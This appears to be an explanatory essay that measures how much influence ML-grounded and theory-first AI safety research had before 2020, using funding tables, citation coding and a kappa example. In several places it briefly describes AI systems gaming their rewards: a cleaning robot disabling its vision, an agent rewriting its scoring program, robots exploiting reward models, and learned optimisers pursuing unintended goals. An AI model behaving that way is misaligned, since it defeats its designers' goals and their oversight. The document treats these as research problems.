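# How much weight machine-learning-based and theory-first AI safety research carried before 2020, measured by money, staff and citations

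## The two groups and what "influence" means here

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to build it so that it does not. Before 2020, only a few dozen people worked on the risk that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. They broadly agreed that machines might one day exceed human abilities. They also broadly agreed that nobody knew how to make such machines reliably do what people want, a problem the field calls alignment, but they disagreed about where to start.

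ML-grounded researchers started from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand, and especially from deep learning, which does this with large neural networks. They asked how such systems fail and how to train them better. Theory-first researchers thought that nobody could justifiably trust a powerful agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) without a mathematical or conceptual account of what reliable reasoning and decision-making consist of, and that this account had to come before any design. Theory-first work centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

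### A digit of π and a backflip

Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt about things a reasoner could work out from what it knows but hasn't yet. For example, anyone with a computer can find the 87,653rd digit of π, but someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. Standard probability theory rules out that answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since in logic a true statement is implied by any statement. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows, which no real machine can do.

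*Logical Induction*, by five MIRI researchers (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), offered a partial solution modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it must buy or sell. Very roughly, a reasoner passes the paper's test if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently, and that risks only a limited loss, can earn unlimited profits from it. Suppose a reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every large n. A trader who keeps selling these shares collects 50 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining 40 cents a share on average, forever. To pass the test, the reasoner has to let the price settle near 10 cents. The paper gave an algorithm and proved that it passes. It also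 called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm wastes computing resources and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear.

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it thinks through the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. This matters for safety because nobody can explain why a smarter-than-human system should be trustworthy when it reasons this way without first being able to say what it means to do so well.

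The ML-grounded example is a backflip. Most people recognise a good one, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by learning the formula from people's judgements. The authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies building advanced AI. In their set-up the robot tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of the two. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the robot's reward. If the model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

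$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is about 73%. If the person picks clip 2 instead, training shifts the model's rewards towards clip 2. These steps run at the same time, so the person sees new clips as the robot improves. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip. By running the system, Christiano and colleagues also found that the robot could exploit weaknesses in the reward model if they did not keep collecting judgements during training.

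The logical induction theorems hold for any reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion, including ones nobody has built, but no engineer could use the algorithm. The preference method worked on video games and simulated robots, but had no proof that it would keep working on a system smarter than the people judging video clips of its behavior. Much of the disagreement between the groups is about which of these shortcomings is more acceptable.

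### Two research agendas

Each example belongs to a larger programme. MIRI first published its agenda, with six supporting papers, in December 2014 and renamed it "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a newer agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein posed three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making an agent that helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of their topics fall under reliability. Besides studying logical uncertainty, they asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision good, and how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor.

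Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for theory. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers could use the description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. They granted that in many fields application had come before theory, but argued that theory should come first when mistakes can kill people.

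In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can only occasionally ask people whether it has thrown out something they wanted (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The paper suggested experiments for each problem. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively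 without talk of superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, because those probably need the most work and could most change the overall picture, while *Concrete Problems* starts with the long-term problems that apply best to current systems, because those are the easiest to connect to what AI researchers already do. MIRI still told its newsletter readers that the *Concrete Problems* agenda was "very promising", and in the same year it launched a machine learning agenda of its own. That agenda ended when two of its authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*.

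### Who worked where

MIRI is the oldest of the organisations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the problem. They made technical research their main work only in 2013, the year they changed the institute's name.

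The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) describes its early work as largely on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. FHI doesn't fit clearly into either group, because its researchers worked on both decision theory and reinforcement learning with a human in the loop. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reports that these two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014.

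New money and new employers then arrived quickly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in Boston in 2014, ran a grants programme in 2015 with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest grantmaker in AI safety in this period. FLI's programme funded both kinds of work. The projects listed in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) include one at MIRI and several on learning what people want by observing them.

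OpenAI started in 2015, and its safety work picked up the following year. In London, DeepMind, which Google owned, hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its safety group in late 2016. Business Insider noted that Krakovna had co-founded FLI and that Leike was also a research associate at FHI. The Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind held monthly safety seminars together. (Google has since merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind.)

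The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the launch, listed CHAI's planned topics, ranging from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, to conceptual questions about ideal value systems.

The organisations matched the two ways of working only roughly. People moved between them, collaborated across them and took money from the same funders.

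### Effort, output, uptake and influence

Agenda-setting influence is the effect a person or group has on which problems others in the field choose to work on. Measuring it directly would require comparing what those others worked on with what they would have worked on if the person or group had never existed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so anyone measuring influence has to count a proxy.

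Effort, output and uptake can all be counted. Effort is money and staff, and output is mainly papers. Uptake is what other people visibly do with the output, such as citing it or putting it on a reading list. The three can give opposite results, so treating them all as rough measures of influence can mislead.

Suppose Group A has ten researchers, who write thirty papers on making image classifiers more robust. Other scientists cite the papers hundreds of times, but nearly all of these scientists were already working on robustness and would have continued anyway. Group B has two people, who write one essay describing a problem nobody had noticed. The essay gets a dozen citations, and six researchers elsewhere drop their projects to work on the problem. Group A is far ahead on effort, output and uptake, but it changed almost nothing about what other researchers work on.

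Uptake is the most misleading of the three measures because it looks so much like influence. Amodei and colleagues cited five MIRI works in a single sentence, then observed that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. They had chosen a different direction, but their paper still added five citations to MIRI's count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the 2016 list of problems "commonly cited" and then argues, from real-world cases, that such frameworks leave important things out. That criticism still adds to the 2016 paper's citation count. Citation counts also put MIRI at a disadvantage because Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked uncrowded topics, where few people were around to cite the results.

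Persuading people to enter a field is also different from shaping what they do there. Sandberg's description of field-building covers both, from convincing others that a topic deserves study to developing research agendas. Someone might have joined the field because of Yudkowsky's writing and then trained neural networks for their whole career. MIRI would deserve credit for recruiting that person but very little for their choice of problem.

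Influence can also be negative. Open Philanthropy, explaining a grant to MIRI in 2016, judged that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If that is right, MIRI discouraged people who never read its papers from working on alignment.

### Why the answer is disputed

If theory-first researchers set the early agenda, the field neglected deep learning, the technology behind ChatGPT and the systems that followed it, during some of the years when safety researchers were scarcest. Some evidence supports this. AI Impacts described MIRI's agenda in 2014 as having "placed little emphasis on deep learning", at a time when hardly anyone else was doing technical work. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning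 led to transformative AI within 20 years. But if ML-grounded researchers were already setting the direction by 2016 or so, the neglect was brief and mostly confined to one small institute. MIRI's staff would also dispute the word "neglect". They described agent foundations as agnostic about when and how advanced AI would arrive, and hoped that a basic theory would allow much stronger guarantees than testing could.

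Accounts also differ on who deserves credit for early work. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI had played an important part in publicising and sharpening the problem of giving machines the right values, and had written about it in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. ML-grounded researchers put more emphasis on *Concrete Problems*. Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Krakovna (2016), then writing for FLI, called the paper a milestone in setting concrete research objectives in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*.

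Many of the people best placed to judge were also participants. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers review MIRI's papers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the funder's opinion is a poor independent check on which group had the better agenda. Their verdict may still have been right. Outside academics who reviewed some of the same papers were also mostly unimpressed, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In the week *Concrete Problems* came out, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, recommended it as a guide to the research the organisation would be most excited to fund (Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*). A researcher who took up one of the five problems in 2017 might have done so because the paper was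 convincing or because grants were likely to go to that work.

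## Sorting people, papers and grants into the two groups

Sorting grants and papers by employer is quick, but it misplaces some of the best-known work of the period. It counts everything from MIRI as theory-first and everything from OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI as ML-grounded. Sorting by content takes longer, and people will disagree about some of the results, but they can identify and measure those disagreements.

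### How to code, and how to check the coding

Coding means labelling each item under a written rule. The right item depends on the measure. For citations it is a paper, and for money it is the project a grant pays for. For staff, the natural item is one person's work in one year, because people change their interests and jobs.

Coders also need a rule for dating papers. Riedel and Deibel's database of research on the safety of transformative AI dates a preprint by its first appearance but switches to the publication date once a journal publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a theory-first paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but is dated 2020 in the database, so a count that stopped at 2019 would miss it. Using the date of the first public version avoids this, but coders should then also read an early version where they can. *Reward Tampering Problems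 and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, appeared in August 2019 and was revised in March 2021, with references to work from 2020 and 2021. A coder who reads the revision is judging a 2019 paper partly by connections added later.

The coding rule, the written rule for assigning labels, needs four labels: ML-grounded, theory-first, mixed and neither. Without "mixed", coders have to force a paper that fits both groups into one of them, and they will probably decide by the author's employer. The "neither" label is for work such as a paper on AI policy, which would otherwise inflate the total of whichever group it was put in.

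Two people then apply the rule separately, ideally to copies without author names. They will agree on some items by luck, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that Pₑ is found by multiplying the shares of items the two coders gave each label, then adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

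Suppose two coders sort 40 papers. These numbers are invented:

| | B: ML-grounded | B: theory-first | B: mixed | B: neither | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ML-grounded | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| A: theory-first | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| A: mixed | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B's total | 16 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 40 |

They agree on 15 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 32 papers, so Pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is

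$$P_e = \frac{18\times16 + 10\times8 + 6\times10 + 6\times6}{40^2} = 0.29$$

and kappa is 0.51/0.71, or about 0.72.

A value of 0.72 counts as "moderate" on the scale used in *A Test of Reliability*, a study of physicians' diagnoses, and as "substantial" on the scale used in *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*. The full table is more useful than either word because it shows that all eight disagreements involve the label "mixed", and none is between ML-grounded and theory-first. The coders should therefore work on their definition of "mixed".

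Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two coders sort 100 papers, each calls five of them theory-first and the rest ML-grounded, and only one paper is on both lists of five. They agree on 92 of the 100 papers, but kappa is about 0.16. Kappa is the better guide here, because the coders plainly don't share an idea of what theory-first work is. This could easily happen in a field where one group publishes far more papers than the other, so coders should report both kappa and raw agreement.

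### Where the employer gives the wrong answer

MIRI (2016) announced in May 2016 that three researchers, half its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda for the case in which techniques similar to current machine learning produce general intelligence. By July, MIRI said it was splitting its time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight problems for the new programme. One was to build a classifier that notices when its training examples don't settle the answer. If every Soviet tank in the training photos stands in sunshine and every American tank stands under cloud, the classifier may only learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. It should ask a person when it is shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues took the problem's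 name, "inductive ambiguity identification", from MIRI's agent foundations agenda, and wrote that it posed the same technical challenge as distributional shift in *Concrete Problems*. Because the problem appeared in all three agendas, a coder can't use its topic to decide which group a paper on it belongs to.

Taylor and colleagues wrote that they differed from *Concrete Problems* mainly in taking on broader, less explored topics, and that they spent less time on ways to build on existing research. They also wanted methods that would still work on far more capable systems, and guarantees as strong as one that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They started from machine learning and sought theory, so "mixed" is the fairest label for their agenda.

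Classifying MIRI's staff time by its 2016 announcements makes the institute look more ML-based than classifying its papers does. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who surveyed the field's output every year to advise donors, had thought MIRI's 2016 shift toward machine learning was a mistake. After looking through MIRI's 2017 work, Larks found the shift smaller than expected, because most of the work was still on agent foundations.

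In the 2019 survey, Larks also tagged papers by subject, regardless of who had employed the authors. The 19 tags, which Larks said were chosen informally, included "Agent Foundations", "ML_safety", "RL" (reinforcement learning) and "AI_Theory". A coder going by title would probably have swapped the tags on two papers in the survey's section on MIRI.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was tagged "Agent Foundations" but was about neural networks. It considered what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. That objective could differ from the one the programmers used in training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned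 to go to doors or to go to red things, and it behaves the same way in either case until it meets a blue door.

MIRI supported the research behind "Risks from Learned Optimization", but Larks noted that its authors also included researchers from FHI and OpenAI, so sorting by employer would split the paper between the two groups. The paper is about how trained systems can go wrong, but it relies on definitions and arguments and reports no experiments. Larks's "agent foundations" tag reflects that method. The tag may also partly reflect a misreading, because Larks called the learned optimiser a "sub-agent" and, in the same survey, described agent foundations as including the study of agents that create other agents. Hubinger and colleagues warn against that reading. They use "learned optimiser" to mean the whole trained network, when the algorithm it runs happens to be a search.

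Larks gave the "ML_safety" tag to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019), whose main result is a theorem. The paper addresses the problem that an agent learning by trial and error may make a permanent error. It illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* earns a point every time and action *b* leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by experiment without risking the trap. Kosoy lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent watches the adviser and acts alone only when it can be confident that an action is safe.

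Kosoy proved limits on how much reward this agent loses compared with perfect play, and on how often it asks for help. Roughly, if the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the limit on its average loss halves and the limit on its requests for help only doubles. The proof assumes finite numbers of states, actions and possible worlds, and the paper has no experiments. MIRI called Kosoy a research associate and described the aim as a deep understanding of learning systems with formal guarantees. Kosoy signed the paper as an independent researcher, gave a MIRI email address, and was due to present it at a safety workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. A coder could defend either label by choosing among these facts. Judged by content, the paper is mixed as well, because it proves a theorem about a learning agent.

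DeepMind had its own theorists. Everitt and Hutter, who were also affiliated with the Australian National University, studied reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever computes it. In their running example, an agent gains points for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses points for pushing rocks there. If it can access the scoring program, it may gain more points by changing the score than by moving diamonds.

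Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. They redesign the agent so that no such chain passes through the scoring program, which rules out that motive however capable the agent becomes. They count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent, so the results don't depend on neural networks or on any one training method. They relate the problem to reward hacking, from *Concrete Problems*, and to two MIRI topics, corrigibility (whether an agent lets people correct it) and embedded agency (how an agent should reason about a world it is part of). Larks tagged this paper "RL" but gave "AI_Theory" to two other papers by Everitt and colleagues that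 use the same kind of diagram. The difference in tags is hard to explain except by the words in the papers' titles.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at CHAI defined the problem of aligning a robot with a person as a game. The robot and the person both get the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. They proved that the best strategy for a person acting alone is not the best one in this game, where acting in ways that teach the robot can earn more reward. They also derived an approximate algorithm. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and ran the method on larger problems.

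This sequence is close to what Soares and Fallenstein had recommended with their chess example, which was to describe ideal play first and then find practical shortcuts. Yet it came from a university group that most people would classify as machine learning. The 2016 paper is mixed and the 2018 one is ML-grounded. The ideas also spread, with Kosoy describing an earlier version of the adviser set-up, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a special case of CHAI's game.

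Paul Christiano's amplification research at OpenAI is easier to place, though not entirely easy. It deals with tasks too complicated for a person to judge, such as designing a transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, several copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Each copy gets a little better, so the person and the copies can together handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

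Christiano and his co-authors tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hard-coded program stood in for the person who would break up the questions. As Christiano and his co-authors pointed out, the experiments therefore give no evidence on whether people can break up real questions this way. The safety case depends on that ability, so its most important part was still an untested argument. The paper is ML-grounded because it reports a training method and how well it worked, but someone who codes Christiano's wider programme could reasonably choose "mixed".

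Christiano is also hard to classify because MIRI thanked him, along with Yudkowsky, for contributing many of the initial ideas in its 2016 agenda. His years at OpenAI still belong in the machine-learning-based group, since the staff count measures what people worked on.

### Does work count if its authors weren't thinking about advanced AI?

Many machine learning researchers studied robustness (keeping a model accurate when someone alters its inputs) or verification (proving that a network's outputs stay within set limits). Their results could matter a great deal for the safety of advanced AI, but most of these researchers had other reasons for doing the work. Including their papers would make the machine-learning-based group very large.

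Riedel and Deibel left out papers that would probably have existed without any concern about transformative AI. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, objected to this in the comments on their post, and he and Riedel debated it.

Riedel's case was partly practical. There were far too many papers relevant to safety for two people to list, and neither he nor Deibel had the expertise to pick out the important ones. He also wanted the database to help donors judge organisations that focus on safety. A stronger reason to exclude this work from a study of agenda-setting influence is that if researchers would have written a paper anyway, neither safety group drew them to the topic.

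Steinhardt answered that a test of motivation turns into a test of employer, because coders can't see motives and go by the name of the lab instead. The database included many of DeepMind's papers on robustness but left out work by Eric Wong, Zico Kolter and Jeremy Cohen on almost the same topics. Some of the DeepMind papers were follow-ups to Wong's. The database also listed one paper by Dan Hendrycks that had DeepMind co-authors but missed another from the same year with four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought this was especially unfair to junior PhD students. He also thought that if a small group at MIRI had worked on verification without attracting much academic interest, the database would surely have included its papers. He asked Riedel why it should then exclude the people who had made verification of neural networks a thriving topic.

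Riedel largely accepted the charge of inconsistency but wanted to fix it by also removing most of the DeepMind work and the imaginary MIRI papers. Steinhardt, who said he was biased in favour of two of the researchers he was defending, conceded that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years. He thought it unreasonable to demand that a paper be harder to replace than that.

Riedel asks whether the work would have happened anyway, which is the question that matters for influence. But Steinhardt is right that nobody can answer it reliably for hundreds of papers, and that guessing brings back the classification by employer that this exercise is meant to avoid.

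The choice also affects the two groups very unequally. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* is deliberately limited to problems that ordinary AI research might not solve, and gives program verification as an example of a topic outside its scope. Larks thought people unconcerned with AI safety were unlikely to produce MIRI's kind of work. Almost all theory-first research therefore passes a test of whether concern for safety motivated it. The ML-grounded researchers chose problems that other AI researchers would want to work on, so the more they succeeded, the more papers appeared that would fail the test. Excluding all of those papers would leave out these researchers' real influence as well as work that would have happened anyway, so the totals should be given both with and without them.

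### The coding rule

The following rule works for papers, people and grants.

1. Date a paper by its first public version and stop at the end of 2019. Code a person separately for each year, and a grant by the project it pays for. If a grant supports an organisation in general, divide it according to how the staff spent their time.
2. Include the item only if its author or funder publicly connected the work to risks from advanced AI. A passing mention of long-term risks is enough, which lets in *Concrete Problems*. Working at a lab with a safety team is not.
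3. Ask whether the work starts from machine learning, i.e. whether it looks at how systems trained that way fail or how to train them better.
4. Ask whether its main result is a definition, a proof or a conceptual argument about agents that would stand without a trained system to try it on. For an agenda, ask whether it mainly calls for results of that kind.
5. If only the answer to step 3 is yes, the item is ML-grounded. If only the answer to step 4 is yes, it is theory-first. Two yeses make it mixed, and two noes make it neither.

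This rule correctly classifies *Logical Induction* as theory-first and the backflip paper as ML-grounded. The classification doesn't depend on the employer, the conference or the number of equations.

Mixed items stay in a column of their own. Adding them all to one group, and then all to the other, shows whether they could change which group leads. In the invented example, coder A found 18 ML-grounded papers, 10 theory-first and 6 mixed. If all six mixed papers count as theory-first, the ML-grounded group still leads by 18 to 16. Coder B found 16, 8 and 10, so counting the mixed papers as theory-first puts that group ahead by 18 to 16. Two coders with a respectable kappa can therefore still disagree about whether a lead depends on how the mixed papers are assigned.

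These are the cases to count both ways:

| Case | Going by employer | Main count | Second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, and the time its three researchers spent on it | Theory-first | Mixed | Each group in turn |
| Learned optimisation (Hubinger and colleagues) | Split | Mixed | Each group in turn |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Theory-first | Mixed | Each group in turn |
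| Reward tampering (Everitt and colleagues) | ML-grounded | Mixed | Each group in turn |
| The cooperative game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | ML-grounded | Mixed | Each group in turn |
| Amplification (Christiano and colleagues) | ML-grounded | ML-grounded | Theory-first |
| Robustness and verification work with no stated link to advanced AI | ML-grounded | Left out | ML-grounded |

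## Counting money: grants, budgets and hidden company spending

Foundations publish their grants and charities report their spending, so anyone can add up the figures and sort them by group. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, which did a growing share of the work from 2015 onwards, did not publish what their safety research cost. Even where the figures are public, two careful people can reach very different totals for the same year.

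### Awards and spending

An analyst can count money when a funder promises it or when a research group spends it. Awards are easier to find and show what a funder wanted at the time, but spending is a better guide to effort, since a team can't do research with money it hasn't received.

Counting grants in the year they were awarded can give very different totals from spreading them over their terms, because funders often paid for several years at once. Open Philanthropy awarded $38.9 million in 2017 and only $1.2 million in 2018 to OpenAI, MIRI, CHAI, several university laboratories and its own AI fellows. But the 2017 grants ran for three or four years each. Spreading every multi-year grant evenly over its term puts about $13.7 million in 2018, not counting the fellows.

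Spreading a grant evenly over its years is a guess. It fits some grants well, such as a Stanford grant that Open Philanthropy planned to pay at $320,000 to $350,000 a year. Other money moved more slowly. Seb Farquhar, who estimated the field's spending in a 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, allowed for the months that university bureaucracies take to release funds. He assumed that the recipients of FLI's 2015 grants spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. One of those grants was $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. Counting it when it was awarded puts the full amount in 2015, while Farquhar's percentages put $92,500 in 2016, $77,500 in 2017 and $80,000 in later years. He took the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants.

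New centres also take time to hire staff. When CHAI opened in 2016, Stuart Russell thought it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year with full funding, and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with its advisers. CHAI spent $1.45 million in 2018 and did not reach $2 million until 2019.

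Award records can also conflict or change. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) gives July 2017 as the award date of the $2.4 million grant to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), but Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* gives May 2017. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.) The difference doesn't affect yearly totals here, but it could for a grant made around New Year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the funder added money to a February 2019 grant that November and replaced the old amount with the new one, so a figure copied that summer is lower than the current one.

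### Counting a dollar once

Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another to pass on, makes it easy to count the same dollar twice. In 2015 Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the proposals it had received. FLI's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, has the combined sum in its title, but FLI planned to award only about $7 million at first, to 37 recipients, and to keep $4 million for later. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later FLI summary, gives a total of $6.5 million for the same recipients. An analyst could therefore use $11 million, $7 million or $6.5 million as the size of the programme.

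Adding up several kinds of records makes double counting worse. Fallenstein's $250,000 appears in FLI's awards and again in MIRI's budget, and if Open Philanthropy's money paid for any of it, that part appears a third time in Open Philanthropy's awards. Counting each dollar only at the organisation that finally spends it avoids this problem. Farquhar tried to do so, listing FLI's largest grant, $1.5 million for an Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI strategy, under the Future of Humanity Institute, which ran the centre. He admitted that, with so much regranting, some double counting may have slipped through.

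The organisation that receives a payment may not be the one that does the work. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Someone searching for payments to MIRI would find this grant and probably code it as theory-first.

Searching by subject has the opposite problem, because it can miss AI grants filed under other categories. In March 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000 for general support and filed the grant under global catastrophic risks, although FLI was to use the money mainly to run a competition for technical research on AI risk.

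General support, which the recipient may spend as it likes, causes much bigger errors when the recipient does several kinds of work. At MIRI, it paid for fundraising and workshops as well as research. At OpenAI, it could pay for building more capable AI, which neither machine-learning-based nor theory-first researchers would count as safety research.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of superintelligent machines destroying humanity. If safety was only part of an organisation's work, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, because he couldn't easily judge its relevance or find its cost. He estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Coefficient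 Giving alone gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 60 times his estimate for the whole field in 2016.

To estimate company spending, Farquhar asked researchers inside and outside the companies how much time each person spent on safety. He then multiplied the equivalent number of full-time researchers by $300,000 a year. He called this figure very loose and meant it to cover overheads and computing as well as pay. For OpenAI in 2016, he guessed one full-time researcher and half of another's time, so his estimate was $450,000.

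Grouping his estimates by employer gives the following, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's technical work | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| CHAI and other technical projects | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach and training | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

(The 2016 column falls slightly short of the total because of rounding.)

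MIRI accounted for essentially all technical AI safety spending in 2014, 70% in 2015 and 40% in 2016. Its share fell even though its own spending nearly doubled, because other organizations' spending grew from almost nothing. If theory-first work ever accounted for most of the field's technical spending, it did so in 2014 and 2015.

The company estimates for these years are less reliable than they look. The $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015 is half a researcher's annual cost, but OpenAI launched only in December. Farquhar's $1 million for DeepMind in 2016 would pay for more than three researchers for the whole year, but he noted that most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the very end of the year. If DeepMind's figure were kept at its 2015 level of $400,000, the three companies' total for 2016 would fall from $1.6 million to $1 million, and MIRI's share of technical spending would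 be about 45%.

The MIRI row also needs adjusting, because not all of MIRI's research that year was theory-first. If its staff split their time equally between agent foundations and the machine learning agenda from June onwards, about $540,000 of the $1.84 million moves to "mixed", and MIRI's theory-first spending falls to $1.3 million, or 28% of the original technical total.

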